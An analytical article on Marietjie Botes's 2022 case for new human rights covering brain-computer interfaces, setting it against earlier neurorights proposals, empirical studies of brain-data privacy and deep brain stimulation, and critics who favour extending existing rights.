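# Marietjie Botes on brain-computer interfaces, neurorights and human rights law

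## Brain-computer interfaces and the first neurorights proposals, up to 2021

Marietjie Botes is a South African legal scholar. She practised as an attorney for 20 years, specialising in health law and biotechnology, and earned a doctorate in biotechnology law in 2017. In 2022, while a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, she presented "Brain Computer Interfaces and Human Rights: Brave new rights for a brave new world" at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In the paper, she argued for new human rights to mental privacy, identity, agency and fair access to cognitive augmentation. She has since joined a project on the governance of brain data at the University of Texas at Austin, according to her profile at Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics.

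In 2017, two groups of authors published the first lists of interests that they wanted human rights law to protect against misuse of devices that read or alter the brain. These proposed rights are now called neurorights.

### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects a brain to a computer or other device to read brain activity, alter it, or both. It is a kind of neurotechnology, a term for any device or method that measures or changes nervous system activity. In *The brain-computer interface*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Becht (2020) divides the core technology into a device that records or stimulates brain activity and a "decoder", an algorithm that extracts information from the recording or creates the signal for the stimulation.

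Yuste and Goering (2017), in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, imagine a paralysed man who moves a robotic arm using a chip in his brain. When he rehearses the movement in his mind, neurons fire, and electrodes on the chip pick up the electrical activity. A wire through the skull, or a wireless link, carries the signal to a computer, where a decoder turns it into a command that moves the arm. The decoder works only after training, in which the man rehearses known actions and the algorithm learns which patterns of activity go with each one.

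This is much narrower than reading thoughts. Josh Chartier, a researcher in San Francisco whom Becht interviewed, was turning brain signals into synthetic speech. He decoded the activity that controls the vocal tract during speech, because the neural activity that corresponds to a particular word is very hard to find. His volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes to monitor their seizures. Becht thought this method less worrying for privacy than others, because it depends on the speaker's conscious effort.

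Brain-computer interfaces can also send signals into the brain. Deep brain stimulation, which American regulators approved in 1997 for essential tremor and Parkinson's disease, delivers electrical impulses through implanted electrodes. Other devices stimulate the brain from outside the skull with a weak current or a magnetic field. Some systems both record and stimulate, such as a prosthetic limb that takes commands from the brain and sends back information about touch. In *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (2021), Yuste, Genser and Herrmann report that scientists recorded a mouse's brain activity while it ate, then stimulated the same parts of its brain and made it eat again, whether or not it wanted to.

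How much a BCI can record depends mostly on where its sensors are. A typical headset uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp measure small voltage changes caused by currents in the neurons below. The electrodes are too far from the neurons to pick out the activity of individual cells, and Becht judged in 2020 that non-invasive BCIs could support only simple choices between two options. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, locates activity more precisely, but it needs a large scanner and takes about one reading per second, while neurons fire around 100 times a second.

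Implants get much closer. The best arrays of 2020 had up to a thousand channels and could monitor hundreds of neurons, but only in one area of the brain, and their recordings got worse over time. A general-purpose BCI would have to sample tens or hundreds of thousands of sites. It would also need a theory of what the signals mean, which neuroscientists did not have.

A brain recording too coarse to reveal what someone is thinking may still reveal who they are. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, describe an experiment in which 45 volunteers read a list of 75 acronyms while researchers recorded their brain signals. A computer could then tell the volunteers apart with 94% accuracy. The results on hidden intentions are less striking. In one study that Ienca and Andorno cite, scientists used brain activity to identify whether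 people were planning to add or subtract two numbers, with 70% accuracy, where chance would be 50%.

### The human rights law behind the proposals

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, is the best-known human rights text, but it is not legally binding. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty and binds the states that have joined it, 173 by Yuste, Genser and Herrmann's count. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 is also a treaty. It comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union. All three texts protect privacy, but none mentions neuroscience.

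Most human rights are relative, meaning that a state may limit them where the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate purpose. Article 8 of the European Convention, for example, allows a state to interfere with privacy for purposes such as preventing crime. A few rights are absolute and allow no exceptions, including freedom from torture, freedom from slavery and freedom of thought. The absolute protection of thought covers only the forum internum, the inner sphere of thought and belief. Under Article 18 of the Covenant, a state may restrict how people manifest a religion or belief, but not whether they hold one.

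A court can order a brain recording in a suitable case if the recording counts as an interference with privacy, but never if it counts as an intrusion into the forum internum.

Yuste and colleagues see a gap in the treaties because the United Nations' official commentary on the Covenant's privacy article does not discuss the privacy of a person's thoughts, and the commentary on freedom of thought does not mention coercion by technological means. This is rather weak evidence of a gap, since a general rule can apply to a technology that the commentary does not mention. Ienca and Andorno, who also want new rights, concede that existing privacy law could in principle cover data decoded from the brain.

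### Ienca and Andorno's four rights

Marcello Ienca, a bioethicist, and Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar, were both working in Switzerland when they wrote their article. They argue that human rights have always arisen in response to recurrent threats to fundamental interests, and that neurotechnology is such a threat. They take genetics as their model. In 1997 the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights recognised a new right not to know one's own genetic information, while older rights such as privacy were adapted to genetic data. The precedent is limited because this too was a declaration and not a treaty. Ienca and Andorno propose four rights for the brain and mind.

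**Cognitive liberty**, the oldest of the four ideas, dates from the early 2000s, as Ienca recounts in *On Neurorights* (2021). In its full form, it is the freedom to control one's own thinking, including the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology. Ienca and Andorno take up only the right to refuse coercive uses.

**Mental privacy** protects people against illegitimate access to information about their brains. Ienca and Andorno give two reasons why ordinary privacy law may not be enough. The first, which they call the "inception problem", is that brain data are hard to separate from the neural activity that produces them. The law can protect a letter separately from its writer, but protection for brain data has to start with the neural activity itself, before the person has expressed anything. The second reason is that people cannot filter signals they are unaware of, as they can choose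 what to put in a letter.

This right would be relative. Ienca and Andorno reject the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe's demand that the skull be "a domain of absolute privacy", and find good initial reasons to allow a compulsory brain scan, under a warrant, of someone suspected of a serious crime. They argue that many countries already allow compulsory genetic tests of suspects, and that a brain scan is painless. Neither point answers the objection that a scan reaches the forum internum. They are more cautious about self-incrimination. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as a blood sample, from evidence that does not, such as an answer to a question. Ienca and Andorno cannot decide which kind a recorded memory is, and leave the matter to public debate.

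**Mental integrity** already appears in Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Ienca and Andorno think that the law has understood it too narrowly, as a matter of mental health, and want to extend it to interference by neurotechnology. They set three conditions, all of which an action must meet to count as a threat:

- it involves direct access to neural signalling and manipulation of it;
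- it takes place without the person's informed consent;
- it results in physical or psychological harm.

One of their examples is an attacker who hijacks a brain-controlled wheelchair by overriding the user's signal. This case may not pass their own test, since the attacker might tamper with the signal only after it has left the brain.

**Psychological continuity** protects a person's identity, and the coherence of her behaviour, from changes that third parties make without her consent. Unlike mental integrity, it applies even without harm. Ienca and Andorno cite a study of patients with deep brain stimulation, more than half of whom said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. These patients were being treated, so the study is evidence that stimulation can disturb a sense of self, but not that anyone's rights were violated. As an example of how far the right might reach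 outside the clinic, Ienca and Andorno describe advertisers who test images shown for under 30 milliseconds, too fast for conscious perception. This requires no device that touches the brain, so a right that covers it would extend well beyond neurotechnology.

The article's abstract describes all four rights as new, but its conclusion makes a narrower claim. It proposes a "reconceptualization" of mental integrity, supports cognitive liberty, which others had already proposed, and adds mental privacy and psychological continuity.

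Ienca and Andorno also address the objection of "rights inflation", that human rights lose their force if every desirable thing becomes one. They cite tests for new rights from the philosopher James Nickel and the international lawyer Philip Alston. Nickel asks, among other things, whether a proposed right answers a common and serious threat to some very important good. Alston requires that it be consistent with existing law without merely repeating it, precise enough to create identifiable duties, and capable of very wide international agreement. Ienca and Andorno say the four rights pass, but they do not go through the tests one at a time. Precision seems the hardest test for psychological continuity, given how much advertising aims to change people's preferences.

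### From four priorities to five rights

The second proposal came from a larger and more varied group. In May 2017 neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers, some of them from Google and the neurotechnology company Kernel, met at Columbia University in New York and called themselves the Morningside Group. Yuste and Goering set out the group's recommendations under four headings in *Nature* that November.

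On privacy and consent, they wanted neural data to stay private unless the person explicitly chose to share them, and they wanted the sale of such data strictly regulated, on the model of laws against selling organs. They asked for agency and identity to be protected as "basic human rights", through new clauses in international treaties and a separate convention to define prohibited uses. On augmentation, or enhancing mental or physical abilities, they asked for guidelines to set limits and for stringent regulation of military use. On bias, they asked engineers to build countermeasures into their algorithms and to consult likely users, especially marginalised ones. They used the language of rights only for the first two topics and made recommendations about policy and design for the others.

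That changed as the project became a campaign. Columbia's NeuroRights Initiative followed two years after the workshop and later became part of the Neurorights Foundation. Agency and identity became separate items, and all five items became rights. In the Foundation's present wording they are:

1. **Mental privacy**: the ability to keep data about one's mental activity protected from unwanted disclosure.
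2. **Identity**: the ability to control one's mental integrity and sense of self.
3. **Agency**: freedom of thought and the free will to choose one's own actions.
4. **Fair access to mental augmentation**: national and international guidelines to ensure a just distribution of the benefits of neurotechnology.
5. **Protection from algorithmic bias**: protection from biases that technologies insert or amplify.

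The campaigners have been inconsistent about whether these rights are new. In 2021 Yuste and colleagues described them as "a new set of human rights", and Baselga-Garriga, Rodriguez and Yuste (2022), in *Neuro Rights*, wrote of "five new human rights". The Foundation now states that they are not new human rights, and that they rest on existing treaties or on further interpretation of those treaties.

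| What is at stake | Ienca and Andorno | Neurorights Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's own mind | Cognitive liberty | Agency |
| Data about the brain | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Harmful interference | Mental integrity | Part of identity |
| Sense of self | Psychological continuity | Identity |
| Sharing the benefits of enhancement | No equivalent | Fair access to mental augmentation |
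| Biased algorithms | No equivalent | Protection from algorithmic bias |

The last two rows show the clearest difference. Ienca and Andorno's rights all protect a person from interference, whereas fair access is about distributing benefits. The Foundation's wording mentions guidelines but does not specify what an individual could claim, or from whom.

Agency is also a looser idea than cognitive liberty, at least the narrow form of it that Ienca and Andorno adopt. A court can find out whether someone refused a device, but it is harder to see how it would find out whether she had free will.

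The two groups also treat consent differently. For Ienca and Andorno, the typical wrong is done to a person without her consent. Yuste and Goering would restrict the trade in neural data even when the seller is willing. They argue that data from many people who share willingly, combined with other personal information, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who had chosen not to share.

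By 2021 the field had reached some agreement, though not on vocabulary. In *Common human rights challenges raised by different applications of neurotechnologies*, a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca (2021) found opinion converging on three families of rights: mental privacy, mental integrity, and a less settled group concerning freedom of the mind. Claims to equal access had been secondary in the debate.

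### New rights or new threats?

The Council of Europe had taken up the subject a year earlier. Its Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments. In September 2020, the Assembly's legal affairs committee published the report by Olivier Becht, a French member. Its subtitle was "new rights or new threats to fundamental freedoms?"

In a draft resolution, the committee said that BCIs could change the relation between a person's inner self and the outside world, and so posed "unique and unprecedented threats" to human rights and dignity. It suggested that new rights might be a good response, named the four proposed by Ienca and Andorno, and called on member states to consider establishing neurorights in law, as Chile was then doing through a constitutional amendment. It also encouraged the Council's bioethics committee to consider an additional protocol to the European Convention,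 which would give such rights the force of a treaty.

Becht's own evidence was less alarming than this language. He wrote that current technology was very far from achieving almost any of the purposes that alarmed people. Greg Corrado, a research director at Google, told him that current BCIs raised no ethical risks, and many of the people he met in California agreed. Some of them had products to sell, which makes their reassurance less convincing. Alan Mardinly of Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, raised a better objection, which does not depend on the state of the technology. He said that ordinary advertising, which often exploits subconscious preferences, might breach a right to cognitive liberty.

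Becht did not really answer Mardinly. He argued, as a precaution, for setting limits before some developers inevitably pursued harmful uses. He added that existing law would soon become inadequate, but offered little argument for that. The draft resolution was less committed and called on states only to "consider" new neurorights, though it stated that, at a minimum, the general principles of data protection must apply to whatever a BCI records.

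## Botes's 2022 case for new human rights

As Botes summarises it in the paper's abstract, her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, writing in 1948, did not foresee technology of this kind.
2. A BCI can record, interpret and alter the activity of a person's brain.
3. There is therefore a need to rethink human rights and extend them.

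The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, since a generally worded right can cover technology that its drafters did not foresee. Botes also needs to show that existing rights do not cover the brain. The Neurorights Foundation, which defines a BCI in almost the same words as Botes, makes a similar claim. It holds that both implants and headsets expose gaps in regulation, which lead to gaps in human rights protection. That inference is too quick, because if no rule limits what an app may do with the signal from a headset, a legislature can write one without changing human rights law.

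Botes also describes the remedy in two ways, as extending existing rights and as creating sui generis rights, which are new and free-standing. A court extends a right when it decides, for example, that a treaty's privacy article covers neural data. A sui generis right to mental privacy would need a new text, with its own definition and exceptions. If courts can extend existing rights, the case for creating new ones is much weaker. The phrase "brave new rights" in the paper's title suggests new texts, whereas her later work on South Africa relies mainly on existing rights.

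Botes proposes four of the Foundation's five rights. She leaves out protection from algorithmic bias, which is an odd omission for a conference on fairness in computing.

The argument depends heavily on its second premise, about what BCIs can do. Nobody disputes that they record brain activity. How well they interpret that activity matters for mental privacy, and how much they alter it matters for identity and agency.

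### Mental privacy

The harm here is that someone learns from a person's neural data what she has not chosen to tell. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, which Botes cites, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) tested whether this could happen with a consumer device. They imagined an attacker who writes an app for a gaming headset. At the time, two companies sold such headsets for a few hundred dollars and ran app stores for them. Any developer could read the raw EEG signal and choose what appeared on the screen, so the attacker would not have to break into anything.

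The attack relies on the P300, a peak in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something she recognises or that matters to her. In a random list of names, for instance, her own name produces the largest peak. The attacker flashes up a series of possible answers and looks for the one that produces the largest peak.

Martinovic and colleagues tried this on 28 computer science students, who wore 14-electrode headsets. The students first trained the software by counting how often a particular digit appeared. They then watched words or pictures flash up for a quarter of a second each, in runs of about 90 seconds. One run showed the months of the year after the question "When were you born?" Others showed cash machines, debit cards, areas of a local map, or the faces of ten strangers and Barack Obama. For the PIN test, the students memorised a new four-digit number, and the researchers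 used the software to try to identify its first digit.

The software's best first guesses were right for almost 60% of the students on month of birth, 30% on where they lived, and about 20% on the PIN digit, the debit card and the familiar face. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time for the month and 10% for the digit.

The researchers also calculated how much of the attacker's uncertainty the signal removed. With K equally likely answers, the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂K bits, which is about 3.6 for 12 months. If H bits remain after the software ranks the answers, the share removed is 1 − H/log₂K. The most accurate method removed 43% of the uncertainty about the month, or roughly 1.5 bits. It removed 32% for the map, and between 10% and 20% in most of the other tests.

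The researchers acknowledge that they got these results under favourable conditions. The students sat still and followed instructions. In the map test they counted how often their own area lit up, which strengthens the signal. A second method, which could also be trained on an unwitting user's response to Obama's face, removed only 7% to 18% of the uncertainty. An early version of the bank test, which used logos, failed because the students recognised all the logos. Lange, Massart and colleagues later confirmed in *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain* that an attacker can recover part of a PIN this way, but recovering a whole one remained difficult.

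An attack like this can only pick from a list the attacker has drawn up, so it cannot find a thought that nobody has guessed. It still gives some support to Ienca and Andorno's point that people cannot filter signals they are unaware of. A user could try to spoil the attack by concentrating on the wrong pictures, but she would have to suspect it first and keep doing so for as long as she wore the headset. Martinovic and colleagues suggest a simpler defence, in which the manufacturer gives apps only selected features of the signal, such as those related to movement. A regulator could require this of every headset on sale.

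Implants are a harder test because they record much more. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who could no longer speak intelligibly because of a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Each had arrays of tiny electrodes in the motor cortex. Existing speech BCIs decode attempted speech, in which the user tries to say the words. Kunz and colleagues wanted to know whether the same electrodes would pick up inner speech, which the user only imagines.

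In the neural recordings, inner speech resembled a weaker version of attempted speech, and a decoder turned imagined sentences into text in real time for three of the participants. The word error rate was between 14% and 33% with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26% and 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which the researchers tried with two participants.

The participants imagined these sentences on purpose, after the researchers supplied them. Unprompted inner speech matters more to mental privacy, and the results for it were weaker. In one task, a participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, software could tell different sequences apart with better-than-chance accuracy, apparently because she was repeating the directions to herself. It could not do so when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she memorised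 a line drawing instead.

In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the software decoded rose as they counted. Speech decoders use a language model to predict the next word, and such a model might have produced the rising numbers by itself. The researchers therefore used one that treated each number separately.

Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. When they asked participants to think about a favourite film quote, for example, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers add that some people's private thoughts may not take the form of words.

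The study does weaken Becht's reassurance that speech decoding depends on the speaker's conscious effort. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined sentences better than chance, so a user might reveal words she did not intend to say.

They tested two safeguards. One trains the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data but still needs a live test. The other keeps the decoder locked until the user thinks of a keyword, and in tests with one participant, the system correctly detected whether she had done so 98.75% of the time. A ban on decoding inner speech would be worse than either safeguard, because the participants who used the inner-speech decoder preferred it to attempting to speak, since it took less effort.

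"Interpret" is therefore a fair word for what the best implants do, as long as it is not taken to mean reading whatever passes through someone's mind. These implants also need surgery and long training with a willing user, so they are very unlikely to be used secretly.

Language models create a different problem because some of the decoded text may be the model's prediction. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, recommends that developers measure how much of the output comes from the model's predictions and how much from neural evidence. Without that measurement, a court or an employer could attribute to someone a sentence she never thought. A right that only kept neural data secret would not help her much if she had already agreed to share the data.

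### Identity and agency

Botes's second and third rights concern the power to alter the brain. The NeuroRights Initiative's early wording of the right to identity called for limits prohibiting technology from disrupting the sense of self. Most of the evidence that devices can disturb identity or agency comes from deep brain stimulation, mainly in patients with Parkinson's disease.

Some of the reported effects are serious. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, mentions patients who developed hypersexuality and others who became more apathetic. In the interview study *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers raised unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. One researcher contrasted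 stimulation with a cardiac pacemaker, which affects someone as an individual "only very indirectly, if at all".

It is much less clear how common such changes are. Many of the older studies asked patients after surgery to recall what they had been like before it. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, instead questioned Parkinson's patients at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio before surgery. The patients named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing and rated how strongly they showed each one. They repeated the ratings 6 and 12 months after surgery. A care partner, usually the patient's spouse, rated the same characteristics.

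Among the 49 patients who completed the study, average ratings rose. At six months, 23 patients reported a marked rise in at least one of the characteristics they had feared losing, and 4 reported a marked fall. Care partners' ratings showed much the same pattern. These ratings are better evidence than recollection, but the study had no comparison group of patients who went without surgery. Its main measure would also not detect a new and unwelcome trait, such as hypersexuality, because patients rated only qualities they already had and valued.

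Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, reported more negative results, using a weaker method. They asked 17 patients with brain stimulation, and a close relative of each, to recall how the patient had changed since treatment began. Twelve patients thought they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable.

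The same study included 15 patients treated with a medication pump instead of brain electrodes. Eleven of their relatives also reported more neuroticism, so the disease itself may explain part of the change. A change in medication may explain some of the rest, because doctors usually reduce dopamine drugs after stimulation begins, and these drugs encourage the novelty-seeking associated with extraversion.

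Patients with stimulation also tended to say that their agreeableness had increased, while their relatives tended to say that it had decreased. A court applying a right to identity would have to decide whose account to believe.

Ethicists have disagreed for some years about whether evidence of this kind is strong enough to support the claims they base on it. Gilbert and colleagues questioned whether there was enough empirical evidence for claims of personality change. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) aimed, as their subtitle put it, to deflate the bubble without bursting it. They replied that even the trials Gilbert's group wanted might not show whether stimulation directly causes the changes. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) pointed to a lack of randomised trials in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation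 in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*

The literature still contains far more opinion than data. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviewed 77 papers from ten years of work. Of these, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and similar texts, 10 were interview studies, and 2 were original articles with quantitative data.

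Stimulation, or the treatment that goes with it, seems to change some patients in ways they do not want. This supports Botes's premise that devices can alter the brain in ways that matter to identity, but it does not show a gap in the law. These patients chose an operation, and the law of informed consent already covers a doctor's duty to warn them of its risks. A right to identity or agency would be more useful if someone changed a patient's settings without her knowledge. One of the researchers in the interview study worried about such malicious use, but the personality studies are about the side effects of treatment.

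Taken literally, a ban on disrupting the sense of self would also prohibit treatments that patients want. Pugh notes that experimental stimulation for psychiatric disorders may aim to change a patient's emotions and dispositions, because these may be part of the illness. In the Cleveland study, average ratings rose towards the levels patients remembered from earlier in their lives, so some may have felt more like themselves after surgery. The right would therefore have to prohibit only changes made without the person's consent.

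On agency, Pugh finds ethicists divided both on whether stimulation really changes it and on whether it would matter if it did.

### Fair access and enabling regulation

Botes's fourth right deals with the harm of going without a device. If BCIs came to improve memory or attention, people who could afford them would gain an advantage at school and at work. In these studies, the speech implants only restore a lost ability, and deep brain stimulation only treats disease. Drugs may raise the issue sooner, and *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* considers them in connection with Chile's neurorights law. A right to fair access would have to specify whether it covers drugs as well as implants.

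It would also have to specify what duties it imposes. It could require the state to provide augmentation to people who cannot pay for it, which could be very expensive, or it could forbid anyone to penalise a person for not having it, which would mostly mean policing employers, schools and insurers. Blasi Casagran (2025), in *Neurotechnology and human rights in Europe*, groups fair access with the prevention of "neuro-discrimination", but a government could accept one duty without the other.

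Botes asks for regulation that enables the technology while securing fairness, accountability and transparency, the three values in the conference's name. *From Neurons to Conversation* gives some idea of what that would involve for speech implants. The user should control when the device is active. The device should minimise continuous recording, limit how long it stores data, and keep logs that others can audit. Developers should remain accountable for software updates after the device is in use. This also matters for fair access, because an implant is of little use to a patient if nobody maintains it.

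A regulator could impose all of this through medical device rules, without any new human right. But those rules mainly bind manufacturers. They would not settle whether police with a warrant could demand a device's stored recordings, and a human right to mental privacy could affect the answer.

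## New rights or existing ones: the dispute and the laws since 2021

Courts would have to interpret rights written without brain implants in mind to decide whether police with a warrant could demand the recordings stored in one. Neurorights campaigners think those rights leave too much uncovered. Their critics hold the existing-rights view, that courts and UN committees can interpret privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity to cover neurotechnology. Both sides set out detailed arguments in 2022, the year of Botes's paper.

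### The Foundation's search for gaps

In May 2022 the Neurorights Foundation published *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, a review of seven UN treaties by Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022). They identified which articles in each treaty already protect people against misuse of neurotechnology and which could do so with further interpretation. They concluded that the treaties were "ill-equipped" to protect neurorights. Agency was the best protected of the Foundation's five rights. Identity was the least protected, partly because the UN committee that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has never defined the "conscience" that Article 18 protects alongside thought and religion.

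Their clearest example comes from the Convention Against Torture. Under Article 1(1), an act is torture only if it meets four conditions:

- it causes severe pain or suffering, physical or mental;
- someone inflicts that suffering intentionally;
- the purpose is of a certain kind, such as obtaining a confession, punishing or intimidating;
- a public official carries out the act, instigates it or acquiesces in it.

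Suppose the police want a confession. If they force a suspect to have an implant, the surgery alone makes it torture. If they instead put a headset on him that turns his thoughts into text, they act intentionally, as officials, and for a purpose listed in the Convention against Torture, but he feels no pain and may even be asleep. Genser and colleagues doubt that this would count as torture, or even as the lesser wrong of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The Convention also bars courts from using statements obtained by torture, but that bar might not apply to the headset's output, which would give the police a reason to prefer the headset.

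Nils Melzer, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, had partly closed this gap in 2020. He argued that profoundly disrupting a person's mental identity or autonomy could be torture even if the torturer had suppressed the victim's experience of suffering. His argument helps against devices that alter the mind, but a device that only reads thoughts need not disrupt the person's identity or autonomy.

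The example is hypothetical, since today's speech decoders need a cooperative user. It also shows only that a painless intrusion falls outside the Torture Convention, which is about suffering. Other treaties deal with such intrusions. Article 18 of the Covenant gives people absolute protection from being made to reveal their thoughts. If decoding a suspect's thoughts counts as making him reveal them, the Covenant forbids it whether or not it hurts. To show a gap in human rights law as a whole, Genser and colleagues would need a case that falls outside all the treaties, and they mostly examine the treaties one at a time.

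The Covenant's privacy article provides a better example. Scientists can interpret only a small part of an EEG recording today, so a government agency that lawfully stores one and discloses it years later may reveal far more than anyone could have read in it when it was stored. Genser and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule proposed for genetic data, under which whoever holds the data must destroy them once they have served their purpose. This remedy is sensible but doesn't require a new human right.

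The review is also inconsistent about how strong the protection should be. Genser and colleagues call mental privacy an absolute right, which would rule out any compulsory brain scan of a suspect. Elsewhere they accept that courts and police might collect neural data without consent in "the narrowest circumstances", if the law regulates it.

Genser and colleagues are the best-known campaigners for neurorights, but they propose trying existing rights first, which is surprisingly modest given their conclusion. They want the treaty committees to reinterpret existing articles through general comments, the committees' official commentaries. The UN could also adopt a non-binding declaration. They would consider a new treaty only if gaps remained after that. However, they describe general comments as binding on states, whereas international lawyers usually treat them as authoritative guidance that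 a government can reject. Genser and colleagues miss that this weakness is a reason to want a treaty.

### The case for existing rights

Three months before the Foundation's review came out, Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, urged the campaigners to stop lobbying. In *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022), he complained that they had announced gaps in the law without searching for them systematically. The review at least answers that complaint, but his other objections do not depend on it.

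One objection is rights inflation, which Ienca and Andorno had tried to answer in 2017. Human rights override the decisions of elected majorities, so each new one removes some question from ordinary politics. Bublitz adds that most existing rights have not yet been fully realised, and that a longer list would weaken their priority. He would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new right. He also warns that strict control of neural data could obstruct useful research, and that strong mental privacy could keep evidence from the courts.

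The drawbacks are real, but the effect of rights inflation is hard to judge. Bublitz himself says that the list of human rights has grown for 70 years, but he offers no measure of how much force the older rights have lost as a result. The objection also fits poorly with his view that the general right to privacy already implies mental privacy. If it does, naming mental privacy separately might be redundant, but it would impose no new obligations.

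Bublitz's objection that the rights are vague is stronger. "Identity" can mean being the same person over time, having a certain character, or belonging to a group, and the Foundation did not say which it meant. He writes that a right to free will "may be a feast for philosophers, but less for courts". He thinks mental privacy is the only one of the five rights precise enough to support a claim in a particular case.

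Existing rights can be vague too. The European Union's Charter has protected mental integrity since 2000, and scholars still disagree about what it means. Cassinadri (2025) surveys the definitions in *The Right to Mental Integrity*. Some writers define it as control over one's own mental states, so almost any influence a person had not agreed to would violate it. Others require harm, and some of them count only alienation from one's own mental states. Cassinadri would apply the right only to interference that lacks consent, bypasses reasoning and causes mental harm. A judge who preferred an existing right to a new one would still have to choose among these definitions.

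How far existing rights reach is the subject of Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Rights*. The group included Bublitz as well as both Ienca and Andorno, and it took no position on whether new rights were necessary. It found quite a lot to work with:

- **Privacy.** The European Court of Human Rights treats mental integrity as part of private life, and has applied it to bullying at school and to loss of reputation.
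- **Freedom of thought.** This covers indoctrination by the state as well as being made to reveal one's thoughts.
- **Freedom of expression.** It includes the freedom not to express oneself, which could extend to a brain signal, though courts have said little about this.

The group could not settle where privacy ends and freedom of thought begins. That boundary determines whether any warrant could give access to the recordings in an implant. Ienca has argued that freedom of thought was meant mainly for conscience and religion, not for mental processes in general. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza thinks this right can deal with every issue neurotechnology raises.

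A new right to mental privacy would not remove this difficulty, because its drafters would still have to decide whether it was absolute. Its supporters disagree about that. Ienca and Andorno would allow some compulsory scans, while Genser and colleagues mostly would not.

Supporters of new rights reply that courts are too slow. Bublitz grants that a suitable case may take years to reach them, and hopes that international bodies will issue guidance in the meantime. But treaties are slow too, so if speed matters most, ordinary legislation is the better choice. Ligthart, Bublitz and Alegre (2023) take roughly this position in *Neurotechnology*, a comment in *Nature* whose subtitle calls for "new laws, not new rights".

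Another reply is that the mind is special. According to Sciena's *We must expand human rights to cover neurotechnology*, regulation should start from human rights because mental processes are the essence of being human. Bublitz calls this reasoning neuroexceptionalism. He suspects that neural data are not much different from a record of someone's Google searches or movements. Where European data protection law does not cover neural data, he would add them to its list of sensitive data.

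Bublitz also rejects Yuste and Goering's comparison with the sale of organs, because a person who sells a kidney no longer has it, whereas data can be copied. He sees nothing wrong with a games company buying recordings from willing customers to improve its software. This is a fair point about the seller, but it does not answer Yuste and Goering's worry that data from people who share could expose people who do not.

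Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, objects to new human rights for a different reason. He thinks that talk of them overcomplicates the protection of mental integrity and cognitive liberty. He uses the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a claim, which puts a duty on someone else, and a privilege, which means only that its holder has no duty to do otherwise. But a privilege alone is weak protection, because if a woman had only a privilege to control her own mind, nobody would have a duty to leave it alone.

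Critics of new rights do not necessarily want less protection, as much of the dispute is about legal form. In *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, a 2025 interview published by the Catalan university UOC, Bublitz called for a ban on revealing or altering thoughts without consent, even where this made police work harder. He also suggested new criminal offences and perhaps a moratorium on non-medical brain implants. Ienca and Andorno, who support new rights, were more willing to let the police scan a suspect.

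### Mental states without brain data

A right tied to the brain may also protect the wrong thing. Ienca himself has moved toward this view. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) argue in *Beyond neural data* that laws on neural data leave out other signals that can be just as revealing. Eye tracking shows what holds a person's attention, and heart rate shows how strongly she reacts to it. They propose a wider category, cognitive biometric data, made up of neural data and other biometric and sensor data that someone could use to infer mental states.

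They reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands of BCIs, fitness wearables, and virtual or augmented reality headsets. All the BCI and fitness companies said they collected such data in at least some circumstances. Five of the six companies selling virtual or augmented reality headsets either said the same or had policies vague enough to allow it. Only Magic Leap guaranteed that biometric information would never leave the device by default. Some companies may do less than their policies allow.

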